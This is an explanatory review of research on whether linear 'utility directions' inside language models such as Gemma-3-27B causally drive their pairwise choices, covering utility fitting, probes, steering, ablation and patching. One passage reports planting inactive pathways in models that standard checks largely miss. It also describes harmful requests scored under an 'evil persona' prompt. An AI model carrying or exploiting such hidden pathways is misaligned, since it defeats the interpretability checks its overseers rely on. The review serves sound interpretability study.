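# Causal tests of whether internal utility directions drive a language model's choices

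## Utilities fitted to choices, and directions inside a model

Large language models choose between pairs of options with some regularity. Researchers can summarise a model's choices over many pairs by giving each option a number, called a utility, so that the model usually chooses the option with the higher number. They can also often predict these utilities from the model's activations, the values it computes internally while it processes text. It is much less clear whether the model uses the internal quantity that predicts utility when it chooses, or whether that quantity is only correlated with its choices.

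The research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses a prompt that offers two tasks to Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, with the instruction "Choose one and complete it". The model has to begin its reply with the label of the task it picks. Suppose Task A is a competition mathematics problem and Task B asks for three tips on staying organised. Before offering the choice, the researcher shows the model each task on its own, records the activations at the end of each prompt and applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict utilities. The mathematics problem gets the higher score, so she expects the model to choose it. When offered both tasks, the model writes "Task A:" and starts on the algebra.

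Two accounts fit these facts equally well. The model may compute something like a rating of each task, and later stages of the computation may use both ratings to choose the higher-rated task. Or the activations may only represent that the first task is mathematics, while the model chooses mathematics through some other mechanism and the probe has learned that mathematics tends to be chosen. More correct predictions cannot distinguish these accounts, so researchers have to change the quantity the probe reads and observe the effect on the choice.

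### From choices to utilities

Most of this work takes its measuring procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They show a model two of these at a time as Option A and Option B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only the letter as an answer. Because a model's answers vary between samples, they repeat each question and record how often the model chooses each option.

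To turn these frequencies into utilities they use a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 for human judgements of things like weight and handwriting. It treats the utility of an option as a draw from a bell curve instead of a fixed number. Option i has a mean utility μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and each comparison amounts to one draw for each option, with the higher draw winning. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ². Option i wins whenever that difference is above zero, which happens with probability

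P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve: Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98.

In an invented example, a parrot has mean utility 1.5 and spread 0.6, a kayak has 0.5 and 0.8, and a mug has −0.5 and 0.6. For the parrot against the kayak, the difference in means is 1 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the language model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. The figures are the same for the kayak against the mug. For the parrot against the mug, the difference is 2 and the denominator is about 0.85, so the model should choose the parrot 99% of the time. A researcher could forecast this last result without ever having asked the model to choose between the parrot and the mug.

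Fitting reverses this calculation by estimating the means and spreads from the choices. If option i won k of its n comparisons with j, that pair contributes k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, and a computer searches for the means and spreads that maximize the total over all pairs. From here on, "fitted utility" refers to the mean μ that this search assigns to an option. These numbers may not describe the model well. For example, if it preferred the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to the mug and the mug to the parrot, no assignment of means could reproduce all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues therefore check each fit on pairs they left out of the fitting.

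Utilities can be fitted without asking about every pair of outcomes. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes, and used the answers to fit 1,000 parameters, a mean and a spread for each outcome. They started with a random set of pairs, fitted provisional utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs whose provisional utilities were close and whose outcomes had rarely come up so far. Close pairs are more informative because a 20 to 0 result shows which option has the higher utility but gives little information about how much higher it is.

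Other researchers use close variants of this model. The post on Gemma drops the separate spreads and writes the probability as Φ(μ_A − μ_B). The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic curve of nearly the same shape: P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)). Elo ratings, used in chess, are Bradley-Terry utilities on a different scale, P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

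In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) fitted Elo scores to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. They compared 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the model gave the letter A or the letter B the higher score as its next token, rather than sampling an answer. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the model a 99% chance of choosing the tables.

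On all these scales, choices fix utilities only up to a shift and a scale. Adding 10 to every mean leaves the differences unchanged, and tripling every mean and every spread leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. Setting all the spreads to a common value, as the simplified form does, picks a scale by convention but leaves the shift free. Zero is therefore an arbitrary point, and a negative utility shows only that an option falls below it, not that the model dislikes the option. Raw utilities from two separate fits also can't be compared directly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) standardises utilities within each persona, a character that the model plays, before comparing them across personas. The spacing between utilities also depends on the assumed curve used to convert choice frequencies into distances, since a list of winners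 alone would settle only the order of the options.

Models often favour one answer letter, so Mazeika and colleagues asked every question ten times in each order. In their example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever came first. Either order alone would suggest a firm preference for the option listed first. Pooling the orders gives each option ten wins, which the fit treats as a tie. The amount of money still affected the model's answers, because it switched its choice when the researchers raised the money to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000.

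Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that "always pick A" is a way for a model to express indifference when the prompt forbids a neutral answer. They cite as evidence that pooling the orders makes utilities predict held-out choices better across a wide range of models. This is a good reason to pool, but it is weaker support for their interpretation, because a bias towards one letter that is too small to matter unless two options are nearly equal would produce the same pattern. Under either interpretation, the letter can still determine a close choice in any single prompt. Gilg and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning each pair to one order when they measured utilities, which balances position on average, and by running every pair in both orders when they intervened on the model.

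They also have the model choose between two tasks and carry out the one it picks, whereas Mazeika and colleagues have it name the better of two states of the world. The pool of 6,000 tasks mixes real user requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. In the rest of this text, a "pairwise choice" can mean either answering with a letter or starting a task.

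### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, plus a few special markers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and its vectors have 5,376 entries. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the updates from all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Labels such as L23 give the layer at which a researcher reads or changes it.

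Attention lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens but not later ones. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token from that token's residual stream. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content. To update a later token, the layer matches that token against the earlier keys and adds in a weighted mixture of the corresponding values. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the model stores them in the KV cache for reuse as the text grows.

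Much of the experimental design in later sections follows from this layout. In a prompt that gives Task A first and Task B second, the vectors over Task A's tokens cannot contain a comparison of the two, because the model computes them without access to Task B. The vectors over Task B's tokens, and over any later token, could contain one. If someone alters the residual stream over Task A's tokens at L23, the layers below are unaffected, but the keys and values that the layers above compute for those tokens change, and so does the information available to every later token. Information about an option can thus affect the answer without passing through the last token before the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same point about emotional states, which a model can track by attending to earlier positions, without having to carry them forward at each step.

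Gilg and colleagues read the activations for their probe on Gemma at the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the user's message in a chat model's prompt. Because this token comes after the whole message, its vector can contain information from all of it. A short marker for the assistant's role and a line break follow, and then the model begins to write.

They and the earlier post both read the activations from prompts that contain a single task. In the discussion under *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, its author called this a slightly unintuitive part of the method. The pairwise choices are used only to produce the utilities. The probe's score depends on one task's activations, so the probe cannot compare two options. In the opening case, the researcher compared them by taking scores from two separate runs and seeing which was larger. If the model does something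 similar when both tasks are in one prompt, it must use its own mechanism.

### Reading, adding, removing and transplanting

Let h be the residual stream at one token and one layer, and let w be a direction, which is a vector with as many entries as h. The experiments use four basic operations. The examples here illustrate them with two entries instead of 5,376, using h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). This w has length 1, which keeps the formulas short.

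Reading takes the dot product, w·h: multiply the entries pairwise and add up. Here that gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A linear probe is this operation plus a constant,

predicted utility = w·h + b,

with w and b chosen so that the predictions come close to the fitted utilities. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs on 4,000 tasks. That is fewer tasks than the 5,376 weights they had to set, so many different choices of w could match the training utilities perfectly and still fail on new tasks. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the prediction error, and tuned the size of the penalty on another 1,000 tasks. The w that comes out of such a fit is a utility direction, and Gilg and colleagues call theirs the preference vector. Reading leaves the model's computation exactly as it was.

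Adding, or steering, replaces h while the model runs:

h → h + c w.

With c = 0.5, the example vector becomes (3.3, 1.4), and its reading along w rises by exactly 0.5, to 3.1. A negative c lowers the reading. The size of a push is relative to the typical length of residual stream vectors at that layer, so both Gilg and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues state the steering strength as a fraction of that length. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is one-twentieth as long as a typical h. The experimenter also chooses which tokens to steer. In their main design, Gilg and colleagues add the vector over the tokens of one task and subtract it over the tokens of the other, in the same prompt.

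Removing, or directional ablation, takes out whatever part of h lies along w:

h → h − (w·h) w.

The example becomes (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), and its reading along w is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. (If the length of w is not 1, divide the subtracted term by the squared length.) Steering shifts every reading by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between options that are steered equally. Ablation removes those differences, because every vector then has a reading of zero along w and the probe would predict the same utility, b, for the best task and the worst. Ablation leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged, so information about utility can survive if the model also holds it along other directions. A later layer may also write the removed component back. Gilg and colleagues removed the component at every token, at one layer or at several.

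Transplanting, or activation patching, needs two runs. The experimenter records a vector h′ in a donor run and puts it in place of h at the matching token and layer of a recipient run:

h → h′.

Gilg and colleagues used a pair of tasks in one order as the recipient and the same pair in reverse order as the donor, and moved the vector at the end-of-turn token. The formula contains no w. Patching carries over everything that the donor's vector holds at that position, whether or not a probe could read it, so it tests a place in the model and not a direction. A narrower version moves only the component along w and keeps the rest of the recipient's vector:

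h → h + (w·h′ − w·h) w.

Suppose the donor's vector in the example is (−1, 2), which has a value of 1.0 along w. Full patching gives (−1, 2) and the narrow version gives (2.04, −0.28). Both results have a value of 1.0 along w, but only the second matches the recipient in the directions perpendicular to w. In either version, a patch at the end-of-turn token leaves the recipient's own task tokens in the KV cache, where later tokens can still attend to them.

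## What a utility probe can read

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside three Llama models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict a mean and a spread for that outcome's utility from the model's activations. They then used Thurstone's formula to predict which outcome the model preferred in held-out pairs. Accuracy was near chance for Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3.3-70B, it came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the model's choices.

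These scores come from the best layer of each model. In the first version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues also plotted the results by layer, and the errors were smaller in deeper layers. They conclude that large models contain representations of utility. The trend with size is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because small models also choose less consistently. If no set of utilities fits a model's choices well, a probe has little to predict, whatever the activations contain. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's high accuracy doesn't show which features of the outcomes it relies on.

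### New tasks and new topics

Gilg and colleagues designed much of their study around that last question. They fitted probes on Gemma-3-27B and on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba, and kept 1,000 of their 6,000 tasks for testing. They computed the test tasks' utilities from a separate round of choices, so no comparison used to build the probe was also used to score it. The main probe on Gemma reads layer 32 at the end-of-turn token. On Qwen, they used the last token before the reply, a line break, because it gave slightly better predictions.

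Pearson's r measures how closely the probe's predictions follow a linear relation with the fitted utilities. It is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Shifting the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number changes neither r nor the preferences they represent. On the test tasks, the reported r was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The square of r is the share of the variation in utilities that the predictions account for, about 75% for Gemma and 89% for Qwen.

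These figures make a probe look better than it is at predicting single choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on Gemma with an r of 0.86 correctly predicted the model's choice in 77% of pairs. However, the procedure for selecting pairs favours close ones, which are hard for any method to predict.

A probe can do well on new tasks just by learning which topics the model prefers. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues had a language model sort the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction. They fitted a probe on 13 topics, applied it to the one left out, repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. A probe that had learned only topic preferences would have no basis for scoring the omitted topic, yet the correlation fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. Because the predictions were pooled, the correlation reflects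 both how well the probe places a new topic at the right level and how well it ranks the tasks within that topic.

Another of their experiments shows why testing on left-out topics matters. They removed the probe's direction from recorded activations at L32 of Gemma, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the cycle. The later probes predicted almost as well as the original on new tasks from familiar topics, but accuracy on left-out topics collapsed once they removed the original direction. Many directions therefore predict utility within familiar topics, and Gilg and colleagues attribute the later ones to topic-specific confounds.

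### What a task is about and how the model values it

A probe that generalises to held-out topics may still be detecting descriptive properties rather than evaluative ones. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an ice cream, which someone may represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). Holding out topics rules out a probe that detects only mathematics, but not one that detects properties found across many topics, such as whether a request has a definite answer or could hurt someone. If Gemma tends to choose tasks with those properties, a purely descriptive probe would still generalise.

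To estimate how well a probe can predict utilities from a text's content alone, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the same utilities using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This model is a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector for uses such as search. It represents what a text is about and has no part in Gemma's or Qwen's choices. The probes on the two chat models predicted the utilities better than the encoder's probe did, and the difference was larger on topics left out of the fitting.

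That lead has more than one possible source. A chat model with 27 billion parameters may represent tasks more fully than an encoder with 8 billion. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also reports a result that makes this plausible, from a probe fitted on the pre-trained version of Gemma, which Google had trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. On left-out topics, this probe reached 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the chat version and 0.35 for a small text encoder. The probes read the two versions of Gemma at different tokens, so the gap between them may not come from training alone.

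Pre-trained models do not have preferences in the way assistants do, so the pre-trained model's probe score of 0.63 needs explaining. The post suggests that the model may represent what the character it is currently writing would value, or that it may have complex descriptive features that correlate with value, such as "this action leads to food". If the second explanation is right, a probe can predict preferences fairly well from descriptive features, and we cannot tell what the chat model's probe reads from the fact that it outperforms an encoder.

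### Changing the preference and keeping the task

A better test holds the task fixed and changes the value the model assigns to it. The probe's score should then change if the probe reads that value and stay the same if it reads only the task.

In the simplest version, a prompt states a taste, such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* covers eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, each with a favourable prompt, a hostile prompt and six tasks written for it. For each task, the author measured how much the prompt changed the task's probe score and how often Gemma chose it. In an invented example, the prompt might raise the choice rate of a question about cheddar from 40% to 90% and its probe score from −0.2 to 1.1, for changes of +0.5 and +1.3. On tasks that matched the subject of the prompt, the two changes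 had a correlation of about 0.95, and Gilg and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen. Across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, the correlation on Gemma was 0.65.

The 0.95 is fairly easy to reach, because half the prompts push choices up and half push them down, so a probe that only got the sign right would do well. A more demanding check was to measure a full set of choices again under the new prompts and fit new utilities to them. These had a correlation of only 0.11 with Gemma's usual utilities, so a probe that still tracked the usual ones would have predicted the new ones very poorly. The original probe, applied to activations recorded with the prompt in place, predicted the new utilities at 0.63.

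On the descriptive account, the probe might still be responding to the changed text even though the task is the same. For example, it might respond to a friendly word about cheese near a request about cheese. Gilg and colleagues also used prompts that express conflicting tastes. The task might be a mathematics problem about cheese, and the prompt "You love cheese; you find math tedious" or the reverse. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. The correlation was 0.86 when the prompt expressed a taste only about the subject and the task was of an unrelated type. Gilg and colleagues argue that the conflicting prompts don't specify how to weigh the two tastes, so the score must reflect how the model itself resolves the conflict. This makes simple word-matching less plausible, but the probe could still be descriptive if it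 responds to both tastes and happens to weigh them much as the model does.

Another test made a smaller change, varying only the last sentence of a character's ten-sentence biography. One version ended with "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" and the other with "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". Twenty interests and two biographies gave 40 comparisons between a favourable and a hostile version. The probe on Gemma ranked the target task first among 50 in 36 of these comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. In the other four, the target came second, behind a similar task. On Qwen, the target came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both failures involved the same mathematics problem.

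Changes in score tracked changes in choice less closely on the rest of the 50 tasks, and the correlation across all 50 was 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen. The biographies show that the probe is sensitive to a small part of a longer context and links it to the right task. Gilg and colleagues write that a descriptive probe should not respond to the edited sentence. That seems too strong, since a good encoder represents the whole text, including a sentence that names the target's subject and expresses a feeling about it.

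### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

The result that is hardest to explain on the descriptive account comes from a persona prompted to enjoy cruelty. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. They then supplied the probed model's replies, giving each harmful request a harmful answer and each harmless request a harmless one. They applied the probe at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful score.

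With no persona prompt, the difference on Gemma was −4.52, so the harmless version scored much higher. Under the evil persona, the difference reversed to +1.15. A probe on the text encoder, given the same conversations, only rose from −3.23 to −1.01. The control persona, Aura, believes it has subjective experience but has no liking for harm. Aura narrowed the difference without reversing it, so adding a persona prompt is not enough to cause the reversal.

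However, the encoder's score moved in the same direction as Gemma's. Its difference rose by 2.22, about two-fifths of Gemma's rise of 5.67, even though the encoder has no part in the choice. The rest of Gemma's shift is the evidence that its activations carry something about the persona's valuation that the encoder's do not.

Gilg and colleagues tested two models at two positions, the end of the user's message and the end of the prepared reply, and found a clean reversal only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In the other three cases, the evil persona shrank the difference, but harmful requests still scored lower. An evaluative score should have changed sign in those cases too, because the persona wants to cause harm. The model may have only partly taken on the role by that point, or the probe may have been mixing value with description.

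The encoder is not a clean measure of description either, because its probe was fitted to utilities and may have drawn on any evaluative information in the encoder's vectors. At the end of the user's message, this probe separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did. When the prompt ordered the model to lie, the probe's ranking of true and false statements reversed. Gilg and colleagues therefore conclude that both probes capture some evaluative structure but differ in how much their scores shift between personas.

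Results from the earliest layers also favour a partly descriptive reading. On Gemma, probes at L2 already predict utilities with an r of about 0.6. Accuracy then rises smoothly to a plateau between L26 and L35, with no sudden jump to suggest that an evaluative direction appears at a single layer. The best end-of-turn probe reached 0.825, so the L2 probe explains roughly half as much of the variation in utilities. After so few layers, the end-of-turn token probably carries little more than the words and rough type of the request. Much of the information that predicts utility is therefore probably available before the model has computed any valuation. The L32 probe may still be reading a different signal, because the probe directions in early layers are nearly at right angles to the later ones, and a probe from one end of the network does poorly at the other.

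### Why prediction leaves use open

The evidence that the preference vector follows changes in what the model prefers is fairly good on Gemma and more limited on Qwen. But in all of these experiments, the researchers changed the text and then observed both the score and the choice, so the results don't show whether the score affects the choice. The text "You adore cheese" could raise the score of a cheese task and separately make the model more likely to choose it.

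The score could also be a consequence of what the model is about to do. At the end-of-turn token, just before the reply, the model's activations may already reflect whether it will refuse. Harmful requests have the lowest utilities in Gemma, and a probe could score them low by detecting a coming refusal. It would then predict choices well, even when a persona changed what the model was willing to do, without reading a value that the model uses to choose.

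Even if the single-task activations contain a genuine rating, the model might not use it when choosing between two tasks. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how strongly its direction affects choices. The probe on Qwen predicts utilities better than the one on Gemma, but when Gilg and colleagues steered each model along its own probe's direction, Gemma's choices shifted almost completely, while Qwen's hardly changed in a small pilot.

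## What it means for a model to use a direction

A model can "use" a direction in several senses. Each requires different evidence, and some can hold without the others. The steering results that Gilg and colleagues report are therefore not enough to conclude simply that Gemma uses its direction and Qwen does not.

### Five claims

- *Prediction.* The reading along the direction, w·h, predicts which option the model will choose.
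- *Sufficiency.* Adding a multiple of w to the activations is enough to change the choice.
- *Necessity.* Removing the component along w changes the choice.
- *Specificity.* These effects belong to w, and other directions do not produce them at the same size.
- *Mediation.* When the prompt gives the model an ordinary reason to choose differently, the choice changes because the value along w changes.

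Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, separate the first three of these. They had Gemma-2-9B, a smaller, older relative of Gemma-3-27B, pick a number to score points, with pain or pleasure attached to some of the numbers. They treat a successful probe as evidence only that the activations contain some information. They test sufficiency by steering, and necessity by replacing or removing activations.

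Mediation asks for more, because it concerns what happens when nobody intervenes. It can be stated precisely. Let P(x, m) be the probability that the model chooses a certain task when the prompt is x and the experimenter holds the reading along w at m. Let M(x) be the reading that prompt x produces by itself. If x′ is the same prompt with "You adore cheese" added, the total effect of the addition is

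P(x′, M(x′)) − P(x, M(x)),

and the part of it that passes through w is

P(x, M(x′)) − P(x, M(x)).

To measure this second quantity, the experimenter keeps the old prompt and transplants only the new reading. In an invented example, the added sentence raises how often the model chooses a cheese task from 20% to 80%, and the transplanted reading alone raises it to 65%, so 45 of the 60 percentage points pass through w. The experimenter can also keep the new prompt and hold the reading at its old value. If the whole effect passed through w, the model would still choose the cheese task 20% of the time.

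### Four kinds of direction

The table gives the expected results of each operation for four kinds of direction. "Transplanting" here means copying only the component along w from a donor prompt where the model has the opposite preference.

| The direction is | Reading | Adding | Removing | Transplanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only carrier of value | predicts choice | shifts choice | choice stops following value | choice follows the donor |
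| one of several redundant carriers | predicts choice | shifts choice if the push outweighs the other carriers | little or no change | small shift or none |
| a correlate that nothing downstream reads | predicts choice | no change | no change | no change |
| normally idle, but able to move choice | does not predict choice | shifts choice | no change | no change |

The redundant case is easy to misread because a large push along one direction can change the model's choice even when removing that direction does not. Suppose three directions each carry the difference in value between Task A and Task B, each with a value of +1, and later layers choose A whenever the sum is above zero. The sum is 3. Removing one direction leaves 2, and transplanting a value of −1 into it leaves 1, so the model still chooses A. Subtracting 5 along that direction instead gives −2, and the model switches to B. Transplanting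 the whole vector would reverse all three values and also give B.

A successful probe is unlikely to find a purely idle direction, because the reading along such a direction barely varies from task to task. But the probe could find a mixture of a correlate and an idle direction. The mixture would predict choices because of the correlate, and changing the activation along it would shift choices because of the idle direction.

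### From steering to use

The argument from steering to use needs more than the observation that steering works. Written out, it runs:

1. Adding w over an option's tokens makes the model choose that option more often.
2. Other vectors of the same size do not do this.
3. The push works by raising the option's value, and not by favouring an answer token.
4. Later layers process the altered activations as they process ordinary ones.
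5. On ordinary prompts, the reading along w differs between options by enough to affect the choice.

So, on ordinary prompts, the model chooses partly by the value along w.

A steering experiment directly measures only the first premise. The usual control for the second is a random direction scaled to the same length. Gilg and colleagues found that random directions had no effect, which shows that the model was not just reacting to being disturbed. This is a weak control, though, because in a space of 5,376 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√5,376, or 0.014. Steering along a random direction therefore barely changes any particular feature that the model relies on. A direction for refusal, harmfulness or mathematics might shift choices as much as the preference vector does, so steering along these directions at the same strength is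 a much better test of specificity. If one of them also shifts choices, the experimenter can remove its overlap with w and test it again.

The third premise fails if the push acts directly on the answer. A language model's last step scores each token by multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. Bianco and Shiller subtract the column for "3" from the column for "2" and steer along the difference. This raises "2" relative to "3" by construction, and they use it to check that their code works. A direction fitted to value could work because it overlaps with a token direction like this one. Their main task doesn't rule this out, because it always attaches pleasure to 2 and pain to 3, so a push towards pleasure would look the same as a push towards the token "2".

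Running every pair of tasks in both orders separates an effect on value from a preference for a letter. If steering raises a task's value, the model picks that task more often whether it is Task A or Task B. If steering favours the letter A, the model picks the steered task more often in one order and less often in the other, and the two effects cancel. Gilg and colleagues used both orders and steered tasks in both positions. Their control does not rule out a direction that marks a task as the subject of the coming reply without marking it as good, and they acknowledge that some salience-based explanations remain open. Asking the model which task to skip would help, because raising a task's value should make the model name it less often.

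### Unnatural activations and idle pathways

Steering may also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also built a small network in which this matters. It has three units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and it labels an input as class A when the outputs sum to more than zero. Natural class A inputs activate either the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third.

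Researchers often make steering vectors by taking the average difference between two classes. Adding that difference to the network's two class B inputs changes both labels to A. The first unit produces the new label for one input, as it does for some natural inputs, but the third unit alone produces it for the other. Someone who saw only the labels would wrongly conclude that the vector had supplied what normally makes an input class A.

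Grant and colleagues argue that whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. The silent unit doesn't change the fact that the vector is sufficient to change the label, but it does undermine claims about how the network ordinarily reaches that label. Likewise, this objection could undermine the claim that a utility direction mediates a model's choices, but not the claim that intervening on the direction is sufficient to change them.

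One control is to use a natural dose, a push no larger than the differences in reading between real tasks. Steering strength is a fraction of the whole vector's length, so it does not show whether a dose is natural. If residual stream vectors have a length of 1,000 and readings along w run from −20 for the worst task to +20 for the best, a strength of 0.05 adds 50 and lifts the worst task to +30, well above the best. A tenth of that strength adds only 5, which is a natural dose, so choices that already shift there would be better evidence for the fifth premise as well as the fourth.

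Even a natural-looking activation can trigger an otherwise inactive pathway later in the model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which interventions had depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she". The distance from an altered vector to its nearest natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway in this task, because their vectors tended to lie closer to natural ones than the vectors behind genuine successes did.

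Liu and Chen then searched for idle pathways in the unmodified models. They reran each intervention with later neurons held within the range they have on natural prompts and measured how much the model's preference for its answer shrank. For standard methods, including adding a mean difference, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their range, which is some reassurance about steering. But the check missed nearly all the planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only neurons at the last token, whereas a push over a task's tokens first acts at earlier positions and reaches the answer through attention.

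### When patching misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching can mislead when it moves only part of a vector, even though the transplanted values come from a real run. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

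We now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the donor run, although the patch did not change the third value, which normally carries the input. The readings differed because of the first value, which does not affect the output, but the patch also added part of that difference to the second value, which is zero in both runs but does affect the output.

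The other three operations do not reveal the problem in this example. The reading along v is proportional to x, so it predicts the output perfectly. Adding a multiple of v shifts the output. Removing the component along v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. So a mixture of a correlate and an idle direction can produce every result the table lists for an only carrier.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". The model relies on information about the order of the names, which attention in layers 7 and 8 writes to the residual stream and attention in later layers reads. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, contributes little to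 the task. The researchers nevertheless trained a direction in the MLP's hidden activations so that patching along it would act like reversing the names. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead in score over the wrong one. Patching the entire block, which includes the direction, slightly increased the lead. The block has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on later computation. When Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch removed only 13.5% of the lead. A direction they trained in the residual stream did much better. Patching along it removed 141% of the lead, which puts the wrong name ahead on average, and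 patching the whole residual stream vector removed 124%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which they had helped develop, and reject the word "illusion". They take the test that drops the part of a direction the output ignores, and apply it to the three-value network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out the value that carries the input, has such a part. Without it, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The one direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful therefore seems to fail the test.

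That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction v also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. They note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden space swaps the roles of the two directions. The distinction is better supported in GPT-2, where the block has real boundaries and they could patch it as a whole.

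In their reply, Wu and colleagues also call the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch that removed 46.7% of the lead changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so removing almost half the lead is a large effect for one component. Whoever is right about the effect's size, the reply does not explain away the contrast between patching the direction and patching the whole block. Even if that contrast reflects distributed representations, as Wu and colleagues would say, the effect of patching the direction is a poor basis for saying that the model ordinarily uses it.

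Utility directions are less exposed to this problem for two reasons. First, researchers look for them in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every update to a token passes through it. This protection is strongest at the last token, because when the intervention is on a task's tokens, the answer can still draw on keys and values from lower layers. Second, researchers fit the probes to utilities instead of training them to change the output. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the he-or-she task went through those pathways, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Fitting a probe to utilities does not reward finding an idle pathway, although choosing a layer by how well steering works there, as Gilg and colleagues did, can slightly favor one.

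The best way to use patching is to compare several patches. If w mediates the choice, transplanting only the component along w should reproduce much of the effect of transplanting the whole vector, and transplanting everything except that component should have much less effect. These patches can still create unnatural states, because Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between real vectors will put some of the resulting vectors outside almost any natural distribution.

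### Evaluative representations

Gilg and colleagues put their question in terms of an *evaluative representation*. By this they mean an internal state that encodes how good or bad something is for the model in its present situation, and not just what the thing is like. They test a direction for three conditions:

- it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts;
- its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes;
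- steering along it changes the model's choices.

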